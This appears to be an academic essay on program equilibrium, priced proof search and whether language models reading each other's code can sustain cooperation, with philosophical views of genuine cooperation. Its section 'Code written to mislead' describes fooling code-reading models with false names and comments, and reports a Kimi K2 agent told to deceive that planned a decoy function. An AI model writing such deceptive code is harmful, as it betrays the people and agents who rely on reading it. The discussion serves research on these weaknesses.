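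Charging players for memory can also make cooperation easier. If players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times, standard theory predicts defection throughout. They will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires counting the rounds, and Halpern and Pass charge for the memory needed. With their payoffs, the final defection gains 2, which is worth 2γᴺ at the start of an N-round game, where γ weights later rounds as before. If the charge is at least this much, γ is between ½ and 1, and N is more than 2, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. For 50 rounds and γ = 0.9, a charge of 0.011 is enough.

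A charge for computation favours cooperation here because well-timed cheating takes more computation than cooperating. In the open-source game, the charge discourages safe cooperation, since that is the option that takes more computation.

### Three programs and one price

The following example is not from the literature, but it charges for complexity in the way Halpern and Pass propose. Two players choose among CooperateBot, DefectBot and DUPOC(k), where k is large enough for two DUPOCs to cooperate. DUPOC costs its owner c in every match, and the other two programs are free. The payoffs to the program on the left are:

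| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DUPOC | 2 − c | 1 − c | 2 − c |

Two DUPOCs are in equilibrium if c is 0, but not if c is even slightly above 0. Player 1 can then get 2 instead of 2 − c by switching to CooperateBot, because Player 2's DUPOC will find a proof that CooperateBot cooperates and will cooperate too. Two CooperateBots aren't in equilibrium either, because DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot. When c is above 0, the only pair of programs in equilibrium is two DefectBots.

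If players can choose their programs at random, cooperation is still possible. Let both submit CooperateBot with probability x, DefectBot with probability y and DUPOC with probability z. The expected payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2(x + z) = 2 − 2y
- DefectBot: 3x + y + z = 1 + 2x
- DUPOC: 2(x + z) + y − c = 2 − y − c

In an equilibrium that uses all three programs, these payoffs must be equal. DUPOC gets 1 more than CooperateBot against DefectBot but loses c in every match, so the two do equally well when y = c. DefectBot gets 1 more than CooperateBot against either of the free programs and 1 less against DUPOC, so they do equally well when z = ½. This leaves x = ½ − c. Every player expects 2 − 2c, and both players cooperate whenever neither submits DefectBot, which happens with probability (1 − c)².

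| Price c | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | Payoff | Matches with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 1% | 50% | 1.98 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.8 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.4 | 49% |

At a price of 0.1, each player gets 0.2 less than if checking were free. The checks themselves account for only 0.05 of this, since half the players pay 0.1. The other 0.15 comes from matches in which somebody defects, because the price discourages some players from checking and others take advantage of them.

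Players don't check less often as the price rises, and Kovařík and colleagues find the same pattern in a game where only one player can check. A customer considers trusting a company's AI with her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. For $7,000, she can simulate the AI to see what it will do. In the cooperative equilibrium, the AI defects with probability 7%, and she simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without simulating it. If the simulation cost $14,000, the AI would defect with probability 14%, but she would still simulate it with probability 5/6. Her rate of checking stays the same because it has to keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the company doesn't pay for the check.

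Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation makes both players better off in games where lack of trust is the only obstacle, but it can hurt both in other games. In one of their examples, two potential business partners would keep their profits in an account that one of them protects with a password. If the other can cheaply simulate how the password holder chooses passwords, the password holder refuses to start the business.

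### When the price is too high

When c is above ½, the mixture of all three programs would need a negative share of CooperateBots, so it cannot exist. When c is below ½, there is also an equilibrium in which players submit DefectBot with probability 1 − c and DUPOC with probability c, but everybody gets only 1. This equilibrium also disappears above ½, because a player who switched to CooperateBot would get 2c, which is more than 1. Universal defection is then the only symmetric equilibrium.

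A successful check is worth up to 1, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At a price of 0.7, two players who both submitted DUPOC would get 1.3 each, compared with 1 each from two DefectBots. But they can't sustain this, because each would do better by submitting CooperateBot and letting the other check. Cooperation breaks down at a price of 0.5, even though checking would be worthwhile for the pair at any price below 1.

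The example assumes that searching lowers DUPOC's payoff by the same amount against every opponent, although failed searches usually take much longer. Suppose a successful search lowers the payoff by a and a failed one lowers it by b. The same calculation gives DefectBot a share of a/(1 + a − b), and the mixture exists as long as a + b is less than 1. If a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, only about 2% of players submit DefectBot. But with a = 0.01, b must stay below 0.99, so DUPOC's owner would have to cut off hopeless searches, which the bounded Löb theorem doesn't allow for.

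A population might also not stay at the mixture. Suppose programs spread when they earn more than the average, as in the simulations of Duclaux and colleagues, where proof search was free. At c = 0.1, small departures from the mixture grow into wider and wider cycles. When DefectBots are rare, CooperateBots replace DUPOCs. DefectBots then multiply at the expense of the CooperateBots, and DUPOCs recover only if enough of them are left. In a population otherwise made up of DefectBots, their share must be above c. Almost every population that starts with all three programs therefore ends in universal defection.

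Chance and mutation can restart the cycle. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a repeated game with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit for tat, which carried a small payoff deduction. Their finite populations kept oscillating among the three, although universal defection was the only equilibrium in which switching to any other strategy would lower a player's payoff. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) warn against using this model to explain cooperation, because two of its three strategies are cooperative. In a version without the deduction, cooperation became less common when they added the other strategies that respond to an opponent's last move. The example with DUPOC also has two cooperative programs and only one that always defects, so its percentages probably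 overstate cooperation too.

### Punishing programs that don't check

DUPOC loses its equilibrium because it cooperates with CooperateBot just as it does with another DUPOC. The exact-copy program defects against CooperateBot, so two copies remain in equilibrium as long as comparing the texts lowers each one's payoff by no more than 1. When checking lowers payoffs, the cruder check therefore has the advantage, partly because comparing texts takes little work and partly because DUPOC's tolerance, which makes it useful among programs with different code, also lets other programs skip the check and still get its cooperation.

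PrudentBot can cooperate with partners whose code differs from its own, but it defects against CooperateBot because it also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Suppose this extra test lowers PrudentBot's payoff by e, for a total reduction of c + e, and assume that a version with a limited proof search works as intended. If the only alternatives are CooperateBot and DefectBot, two PrudentBots get 2 − c − e each. A player who switches to CooperateBot gets 0, and one who switches to DefectBot gets 1, so the PrudentBots are in equilibrium whenever c + e is at most 1.

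If DUPOC is also available, it undercuts PrudentBot. DUPOC passes the DefectBot test without carrying out such a test itself, so it gets 2 − c against PrudentBot. Two PrudentBots are therefore not in equilibrium if e is above 0. But a few PrudentBots are enough to support a much better mixture than before:

- CooperateBot has probability e. PrudentBot gets 1 more than DUPOC against each CooperateBot, which exactly pays for the DefectBot test.
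- PrudentBot has probability c/2. CooperateBot gets 0 instead of 2 against it, which cancels what CooperateBot saves by not checking.
- DUPOC has the remaining probability, 1 − e − c/2.

A mixture of CooperateBot, PrudentBot and DUPOC is an equilibrium as long as c + 2e is at most 1, because each of them then gets 2 − c, which is at least the 1 + 2e that DefectBot would get. If c and e are both 0.1, players submit CooperateBot 10% of the time, PrudentBot 5% and DUPOC 85%. They get 1.9 each and both cooperate in 99% of matches, compared with 1.8 and 81% without PrudentBot. Cooperation also survives when c is larger. With c = 0.6 and e = 0.1, each player gets 1.4, whereas without PrudentBot the only equilibrium would be universal defection. Small departures from the mixture grow, as they do without PrudentBot, but only about a tenth as fast when c and e are both 0.1.

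The size of e would depend on the logic PrudentBot uses. If PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system for the DefectBot test than for its other test, PrudentBot's author may be able to prepare one general proof that covers every DUPOC. If it uses the same system for both, the failure certificate it needs may not fit into its budget, and its owner would then pay for the tests without getting cooperation.

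PrudentBot also has to recognise CooperateBot quickly, because its gains from those matches have to make up for the DefectBot test. A search for a proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot will fail, but it may take a long time. PrudentBot could avoid the wait by searching at the same time for a proof that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. This proof is short for CooperateBot, and PrudentBot could stop and defect once it found it.

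## Do language models check each other's code when they play these games?

An agent that can't feasibly run a proof search could instead read its partner's code and judge what the partner will do. Language models can do this for code that nobody has proved anything about. In the first experiments with language models in open-source games, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the models studied each other's code, but the programs they wrote soon made much less use of it.

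### Predicting cooperation from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can tell from a program's code whether it will cooperate. They gave twelve models from 2024 and 2025 the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to find the correct answers.

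They also tested two altered versions of the code. In one they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy, with neutral ones. In the other they turned nearly all names into random strings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models:

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | Names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
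| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason before they answer. The other four did so because the prompt told them to, which made a large difference for some models. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Models did worse on the 85 strategies that act partly at random, perhaps in part because the correct answer for such a strategy can change from one run to the next.

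Accuracy of 88% on an ordinary collection of programs is weak evidence that a model will be right about a program chosen to fool it. Suppose that Alice cooperates whenever her model predicts that Bob's program will, and that the model is wrong about 12% of cooperating programs and 12% of defecting ones. With the payoffs used here, Bob expects 1.76 if he picks a cooperating program at random and 1.24 if he picks a defecting one at random, so he does better by cooperating. But if he can use the same model, he can test defecting programs until it predicts that one will cooperate, which would take about eight attempts on average, and then he gets 3.

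The test is also easier than the problem that DUPOC has to solve. The opponent always cooperates and reads no code, so the model never has to work out what will happen when two programs read each other's code.

### What the models wrote

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 play against each other. In each of ten "meta-rounds", both copies described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing a new program, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the history of play. The new program also received the opponent's current code as text while it played. So the model could check the old program by reading it, and its own program could check the new one by analysing its code.

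One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins of two colours on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it as cooperatively as possible, or maximise it and deceive the opponent where that helps.

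To measure the second kind of check, they traced how far the opponent's code influenced each program's decisions. This influence was greatest in the first meta-round, when the model had no earlier program to read, and then fell sharply. But the models kept responding to their opponents. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as developed independently of the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat, which don't need the opponent's code.

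So in most of the checking, a model judged a program that its opponent was about to replace. This is tolerable over ten rounds, but in a one-shot game it would be useless against an opponent whose program cooperates in one version and defects in the next.

Agents of all three kinds generally did best against the cooperative ones. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which the more successful kinds spread, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

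The paper calls these stable populations approximate program equilibria, which seems too strong. The simulation compares only three instructions given to one model, so it can't rule out a program that beats all three.

### Similar programs

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, a looser version of the exact-copy program. Two copies of the model wrote their programs independently, and the programs played each other for 20 rounds. Over ten such matches, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. When both cooperated in one round, both cooperated again in the next in 305 of 306 cases.

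These are the clearest cooperation rates in the study, but they don't show that comparing code caused the cooperation. The prompt also included advice to start by cooperating and to fall back on something like tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat programs would cooperate in every round without reading each other's code.

The suggested checks would also be easy to fool. One was to count how often words for cooperating and defecting appear in the opponent's code. Another was to treat very short programs as probably harmless, but DefectBot, which always defects, is about as short as a program can be. A better test would have included an opponent whose code looked cooperative but that defected.

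### Plans that the game enforces

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of making cooperation worthwhile for language models. It leaves open-source games to future work, but two of the mechanisms use conditional rules that the players read before they act. The researchers tested GPT-4o from May 2024 and four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximise its own points.

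In one-shot games with no such mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as here.

Mediation is the mechanism closest to program equilibrium. A mediator moves for every player who delegates to it, following a public plan that sets each move according to who has delegated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good plan is to play C for both players if both delegate, and D for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. A player who refuses while the other delegates faces D and gets at most 1. This works much like two exact-copy programs, except that nobody has to compare texts because the game guarantees that players who delegate use the same plan.

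Under the contract mechanism, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. For example, if whoever defects must pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so neither player needs to predict the other.

The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which one to use. In the other two mechanisms, players either met the same partner repeatedly or met changing partners whose past behaviour they could see. The table gives average scores over four games, where 0 means the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation:

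| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, so we can't tell from the existence of a cooperative equilibrium whether models will reach it. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that this may depend partly on "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new incentives, whereas a partner's history needs interpretation. Models cooperated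 less when they received more history, which fits this explanation.

Reading a plan also wasn't always enough for the weaker models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, the proposed mediators made delegation an equilibrium 80 to 89% of the time, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an action was best but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

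In these experiments, as in the open-source games, a model checks by reading and then judging, but it has much less to judge. The rules of the game ensure that the mediator's plan is the one that will run and that the other player will pay, so the model doesn't need to check either.

A follow-up experiment removed this protection. Models received a score for how similarly they and their partner tend to decide, and generally cooperated more when the score was higher. But Tewolde reports that arbitrary scores had much the same effect as scores from a meaningful evaluation. If so, anyone who can influence the score can influence whether the models cooperate.

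### Learned policies in place of proofs

One neural network cannot usefully take another's millions of parameters as input, so in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model, o4-mini, write each agent's policy as ordinary code. On each agent's turn, the model reads the partner's code, writes a program in response, runs the two programs together, and revises its own using the scores and any error messages.

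Here a model reads the code and the programs are then run, which gives better evidence than reading alone. In three simple coordination games, the programs reached the best joint outcome almost at once. In one of them, the players get 11 each if they coordinate on the best pair of actions but lose 30 each if only one of them plays its action from the next-best pair. In a harder task, where two agents must meet on a grid to collect food, the results were unstable and got worse in later steps, so the method kept the best pair of programs it had found.

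All of these tasks are cooperative, and in the three matrix games the two players always get the same payoff. Lin and colleagues justify full disclosure of code in such settings by saying that nobody has a reason to deceive. The method may not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads the partner's code while writing its own, but the finished program doesn't receive that code as input. It therefore can't punish a partner who switches to another program, so in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the partner's best reply is always to defect.

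*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) uses neither proofs nor language models. Each player chooses a number between −5 and 5. A player's probability of cooperating rises with their own number and with the other player's, and the coupling κ sets how much the other's number counts relative to their own. At κ = 0, players ignore each other. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + κθ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' numbers and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Both players then adjust their numbers in small steps, each trying to raise only their own payoff.

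With the payoffs used here, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Suppose both players cooperate half the time. If Player 1 raises θ₁ enough to cooperate more often by a small amount x, Player 2 cooperates more often by κx. Player 1 loses x and gains 2κx, so Player 1 benefits if κ is greater than ½. This is the same threshold as for grim trigger and for the simulating program that sometimes cooperates outright. With the payoffs that Todorov and colleagues use (5, 3, 1 and 0), the threshold is 3/7.

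Players can learn to cooperate without being in equilibrium, though. At κ = 0.7, well above 3/7, two players who both choose 5 cooperate almost always and get about 3 each, and neither would gain from a small change. But a player who drops to −5 gets about 3.9, because it cooperates only 18% of the time while the other still cooperates 82% of the time. A learner who only tries small steps will never discover this, but an owner who looks at the whole range will. At κ = 1.5, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

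In this model, a formula makes each player's behaviour depend on the other's number, so neither player checks anything. Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other. Players who began with a strong response learned to cooperate, but those who began with none did not reliably do so. This suggests selfish learning may not produce the dependence on a partner that cooperation needs, even when the players can represent it.

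### Code written to mislead

Scrambling names had only a small effect on how well models predicted cooperation, but scrambling only removes information. To cheat, Bob could supply false information by naming a function `cooperate_if_fair`, adding a matching comment, and having it return D.

*CodeCrash* (2025) tests this more directly, although not in games. Models had to predict the output of programs that contained misleading names, comments and printed messages. They readily used plausible false hints as shortcuts instead of following the code, especially when the task was too hard for them. Larger and newer models were considerably more robust, so the size of the effect in 2025 is probably a poor guide to the best models now.

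A cheat also has to make Alice's model expect C where the program plays D, which takes more than confusing it. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) separates the two effects by testing whether misleading names push a model's answers in the direction the names suggest or merely make the answers worse.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that very long chains of reasoning about heavily obfuscated code bring diminishing returns, and that repeated self-correction signals that the model is struggling. The paper recommends running, testing or reviewing code with suspicious names instead of relying on a model's confident explanation.

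The experiments with Kimi K2 come closest to testing deception by an agent that profits from it. In one Coin Game, an agent instructed to deceive planned to predict its opponent's next move while appearing to follow a simple greedy rule. Its plan included a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contains neither, perhaps because the coding prompt prohibited comments, and the loop that tries out each move is visible in the code. The program predicts its opponent's move using the rule from the opponent's previous program, so the prediction could fail if the opponent changed its rule.

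This example shows that Kimi K2 could plan to mislead a reader, but not that it succeeded. The deceptive agents' modest success also does not show that the other agents recognized the deception. By the later meta-rounds, most programs relied on the history of play, so a deceptive program would have had to fool an opponent that responded more to its moves than to its code. No experiment described here offers a model a large one-shot payoff for writing a defecting program that another model will accept as cooperative.

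Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and they leave open whether programs written by language models could meet machine-checkable standards of safety. A model could still be useful without being trusted if it only suggested proofs for an ordinary proof checker to test. Misleading code might then make Alice lose a willing partner, but it couldn't make the checker accept one that would defect.

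## Does cooperation that cannot feasibly be verified count as genuine?

Most people would say that two language models cooperated if they read each other's code, judged it harmless and both played C, even though neither proved anything. Most would hesitate to say the same of two DUPOCs that would play C at the end of a search that outlasts the universe. These judgements depend on what we think cooperation is.

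Genuine cooperation might require only that both agents play C. It might also require that those who rely on the cooperation can verify it, or that agents with real computers can carry it out. Or it might require that the agents act together, with some shared understanding of what they are doing. Each view has support from game theorists, computer scientists or philosophers, though most of them were not thinking of programs like DUPOC.

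### Both agents play C

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" is the name of an action, so the simplest answer is that two agents cooperate if both take it. Conitzer and Oesterheld use the word this way when they note that both agents are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. One can make a good case for this as a definition of genuine cooperation, though they don't offer it as one, because the payoffs depend only on the actions. If two charitable funds both give to a common cause, the money is equally useful whatever their software could prove.

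On this view, cooperation also doesn't depend on anyone's computing power. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that running time matters to many philosophical questions, but not to whether a program has a definite output. A program that halts after 2^(2^10000) steps has as definite an output as one that halts after ten. Aaronson is discussing mathematical truth, not cooperation, but his point implies that there is a fact about what DUPOC(k) plays even if no computer could run it to the end.

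One objection is that this view counts accidents as cooperation. Suppose a program plays C whenever its opponent's file has an even number of characters. Two such programs of even length both play C, but adding one space to either file makes the other program defect. A defender can reply that these programs did cooperate, just not reliably. Reliability is a separate property that we can study on its own, as we do with unexploitability.

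This reply works for programs that run, but not for agents that never act, such as FairBot. "FairBot plays C" means only that a certain sentence of arithmetic is true. Critch and colleagues call such agents "necessarily physically impossible", which means no owner will ever collect a payoff from one. Two DUPOCs that are still searching when they have to act raise a similar problem, because they play C only as mathematical functions. Anyone who values cooperation for its payoffs should judge it by what the machines do.

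### Each agent can rely on the other

In a one-shot game, a player who cooperates with a defector cannot recover the loss. One might therefore say that agents fully cooperate only if any player taking this risk can verify beforehand that its partner will cooperate.

Critch and colleagues come close to this view without stating it. They call any (C,C) outcome mutual cooperation, verified or not. But they call it "desirable" that DUPOC rewards only legible cooperation, which gives other agents' owners a reason to submit code that DUPOC can check.

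Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a case in which verification is essential. In what they call disarmament, players take turns giving up some of their options, as two countries might take turns scrapping nuclear warheads. Each player has to verify the other's last step before taking the next one. Otherwise a country could scrap most of its warheads and find that the other side has scrapped none. Even a sincere promise to disarm is of little use if the other side can't check that it was kept.

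The objection is that requiring verification asks too much, since people cooperate on far weaker evidence than a proof. The requirement also makes cooperation depend on the observer. CUPOD(k) plays C against DUPOC(k), which cannot verify this within its computing budget. DUPOC probably could with a large enough budget, but it seems odd that giving it more computing power should make CUPOD's behaviour count as cooperative.

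A defender of the view can ask for good enough evidence instead of proof. Suppose Alice expects Bob's program to defect if hers does, which would give her a payoff of 1. If hers cooperates, she expects Bob's to cooperate with probability p, which would give her an average payoff of 2p. She then has reason to rely on Bob whenever p is above ½. A guarantee also depends on who the observer is, but that doesn't make it imaginary, just as a safe can be secure against a thief with a crowbar but not against one who knows the combination.

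Critch and colleagues also give a reason to think that verification is less demanding than it looks. Players in a Nash equilibrium need some discussion, mediator or shared theory to lead each to expect the other to play their part, so they already understand each other to some extent. Critch and colleagues suggest that the players could often use this understanding to reveal commitments instead, and so do better than the equilibrium. This is plausible for games in which the best action depends on what the other player does. It is less convincing for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is best whatever the other player does, so two players can end up in mutual defection without knowing anything about each other.

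### Real agents can carry it out

*The Tractability of Market Equilibria* (2009), a blog post, quotes the computer scientist Kamal Jain on finding an equilibrium: "If your laptop can't find it, neither can the market." Lecture slides by Daskalakis (2017) credit Jain with a slightly different wording. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

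The argument behind Jain's remark is that if the participants in a market always reached an equilibrium quickly by following simple rules, a computer could simulate them and find the equilibrium quickly too. So if no computer can do this for some kind of market, the participants can't either.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives strong evidence that some games are like this. It proves that finding an equilibrium of a game with three or more players is as hard as any problem in PPAD, the class of fixed-point problems that also makes some repeated games hard. Chen and Deng soon extended the result to two players. Daskalakis and his co-authors conclude that a kind of equilibrium should be taken seriously as a prediction only if it can be computed efficiently. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, agrees for cases where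 all parties have limited computing power.

None of them discusses DUPOC, but one can apply the same argument to it. If no machine can search through 10⁹⁰ strings, "both programs will find the proof and cooperate" is a poor prediction, even if the proof exists.

In the games that Daskalakis and his co-authors study, however, the hard part is finding the equilibrium strategies. DUPOC's owners can write their programs in a few lines, and they know from the bounded Löb theorem that two copies are in equilibrium for large k, but they can't run the programs to the end. So Jain's remark applies to DUPOC only if "find" includes carrying out the strategy as well as choosing it.

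Critch and colleagues argue that without theorems about how such programs behave, their owners couldn't foresee the outcome of even a single game, and it would make little sense to model the owners as being in equilibrium.

#### Do equilibria need to be computable?

Many economists, however, assume that a Nash equilibrium will describe a market accurately even if it is hard to find, according to MIT News. *The Complexity of Coordination* supports this view with a model in which simple agents interact on a network where a few agents have very many connections. These agents reach an equilibrium within reasonable time, and the paper concludes that hardness results don't make Nash equilibrium less relevant to real behaviour.

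In the model, some groups of agents do settle down quickly, but this is consistent with hardness results, and other groups may be very slow. Roughgarden discusses congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources such as roads. If players keep switching whenever they can do better, they always reach an equilibrium eventually, but the number of switches can be extremely large. Gradual adjustment also doesn't help two DUPOCs in a one-shot game, because they have no earlier rounds in which to adjust.

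A better reply to Jain is that a theorem can guide design without describing any agent that people actually run. For instance, the bounded Löb theorem gives designers a reason to prefer DUPOC's rule to CUPOD's and to prepare a proof before the match, even if they never run an exhaustive search.

Results "for large k" are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as a problem grows without limit. Aaronson accepts that such results need not logically imply anything about the sizes we care about, which here are the budgets we could actually use. But he thinks they have usually been a good guide in practice, and that anyone who rejects one in a particular case should explain why.

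The same standard applies to the claim that proof search is infeasible. Alphabetical search takes far too long at realistic sizes, but the claim that every cleverer method will also fail on some short proofs is asymptotic and assumes that P and NP differ. Aaronson values complexity theory partly because people who use it have to state their commitments. Someone who expects DUPOCs to cooperate in practice has to claim, for instance, that proofs about typical partners are easy to find or that somebody will supply them, and someone who expects them to fail has to deny both.

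Defenders of the feasibility view can accept that theorems are useful guides. If a theorem leads someone to build a program with a prepared proof, that program may well cooperate, but this doesn't mean that a program without such a proof cooperates. Roughgarden applies a similar standard to mechanisms, the rules that a designer sets up for others to play by. Any mechanism that people implement has to be feasible to run and easy to take part in.

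The view also leaves room for compromise. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by switching. Daskalakis and his co-authors say that a fast method for finding these would greatly reduce their worries, but they left open whether one exists. Oesterheld's simulating program is a different compromise, since it loses a little against DefectBot but runs in a manageable time. Someone who requires cooperation to be feasible can therefore count this program as cooperative, but not a DUPOC that searches endlessly.

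### What does a program know?

Whether an agent can rely on its partner depends on what the agent knows. The standard theory of knowledge, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), is poorly suited to agents with limited computing power. In this theory, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation consistent with the agent's information. Mathematical truths hold in every situation, so the agent knows all of them, along with every logical consequence of anything else it knows. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. As Aaronson points out, people can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

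The problem is especially bad for programs that read source code. CUPOD(k)'s code determines its move, so DUPOC(k) would "know" that CUPOD(k) cooperates as soon as it had the code, before it started to search for a proof. Proof budgets would make no difference to what programs know, and any program that read the code of a halting program would "know" its output.

*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) instead gives each agent an algorithm for answering questions from the information it has. The agent algorithmically knows a statement if its algorithm answers "yes". The algorithm may also answer "don't know", even when the statement follows from things the agent does know. If every "yes" is correct, the agent also knows, in the standard sense, whatever it algorithmically knows.

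The definition of algorithmic knowledge fits DUPOC well, though it wasn't written about DUPOC. The algorithm is the proof search, and its "yes" answers are correct because S is sound. DUPOC(k) doesn't algorithmically know that CUPOD(k) cooperates, since its search finds no proof, but it does know that a copy of itself cooperates if k is large enough and the search finishes. One can model a program that runs out of time by giving the algorithm a deadline after which it returns "don't know".

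This definition describes what an agent knows, but it doesn't explain why some things are so hard to know. Aaronson argues that computational complexity is part of the explanation. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. A program that tested each number after it would eventually find the next prime, but nobody would have called that next prime "known". Aaronson suggests that this is because we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1, but no method that we can prove to be efficient for finding the first prime above it.

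The first proof in alphabetical order that two DUPOCs cooperate is like that next prime. For a large enough budget, we can describe the proof exactly and write a program that is certain to find it. But we can't write it down, and for most purposes we don't know what it is.

Aaronson proposes to describe an agent's knowledge by the kinds of questions it can answer efficiently. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, you can probably confirm quickly that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but you might struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, even though the two answers contain the same information. Aaronson's explanation is that you know a fast way to multiply but not a fast way to factor.

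An agent can have every skill that follows from its basic ones without being omniscient. Aaronson argues this using axioms that Alan Cobham published in 1965, which start from simple operations such as addition and multiplication and allow certain ways of combining them. The functions that can be built this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time, so an agent that combines its skills in these ways still can't compute everything.

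Aaronson acknowledges the difficulty that one question can belong to many families. Deciding whether 432,150 is a product of smaller numbers is an instance of a problem that people find very hard when the numbers are large, but also of the trivial problem of deciding this for numbers that end in 0. Similarly, determining whether a partner will cooperate can be hopeless for arbitrary programs and easy for programs built from a template that somebody has already proved to be cooperative. DUPOC would then have to recognise the template to know that the partner cooperates. Aaronson says that complexity theory hasn't come close to a satisfying formal account of knowledge.

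### The agents act together

Two people can walk down the same street at the same speed without going for a walk together. Philosophers of action have tried to explain what makes walking together different, and their answers suggest a more demanding view of cooperation.

Michael Bratman (1992), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists three features of such activity. Each participant responds to the other's intentions and actions, is committed to the joint activity, and is prepared to help the other do their part. More precisely, each intends that they do the thing together, by way of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. Somebody who kidnaps you and takes you to New York may intend that you both get there, but the two of you aren't cooperating. The participants' intentions are also common knowledge, so each knows of them, knows that the other knows, and so on.

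Margaret Gilbert emphasizes obligation. In *Walking Together* (1990), she argues that two people walk together when each has openly expressed readiness to do so and they are jointly committed as a result. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. If one hurries ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain.

Neither account is about programs, so we have to work out what each would require of them. For Bratman, a program would need something like an intention that both programs play C. DUPOC's rule makes its move depend on its partner's, which is a small part of what he means by responsiveness. But it doesn't have the goal of getting its partner to cooperate, and it does nothing to help. A program that sends its partner a proof as a hint comes closer, although one might attribute the help to its programmer. For Gilbert, programs would have to be able to owe each other something. Grim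 trigger punishes a defector, but that doesn't mean it is entitled to complain.

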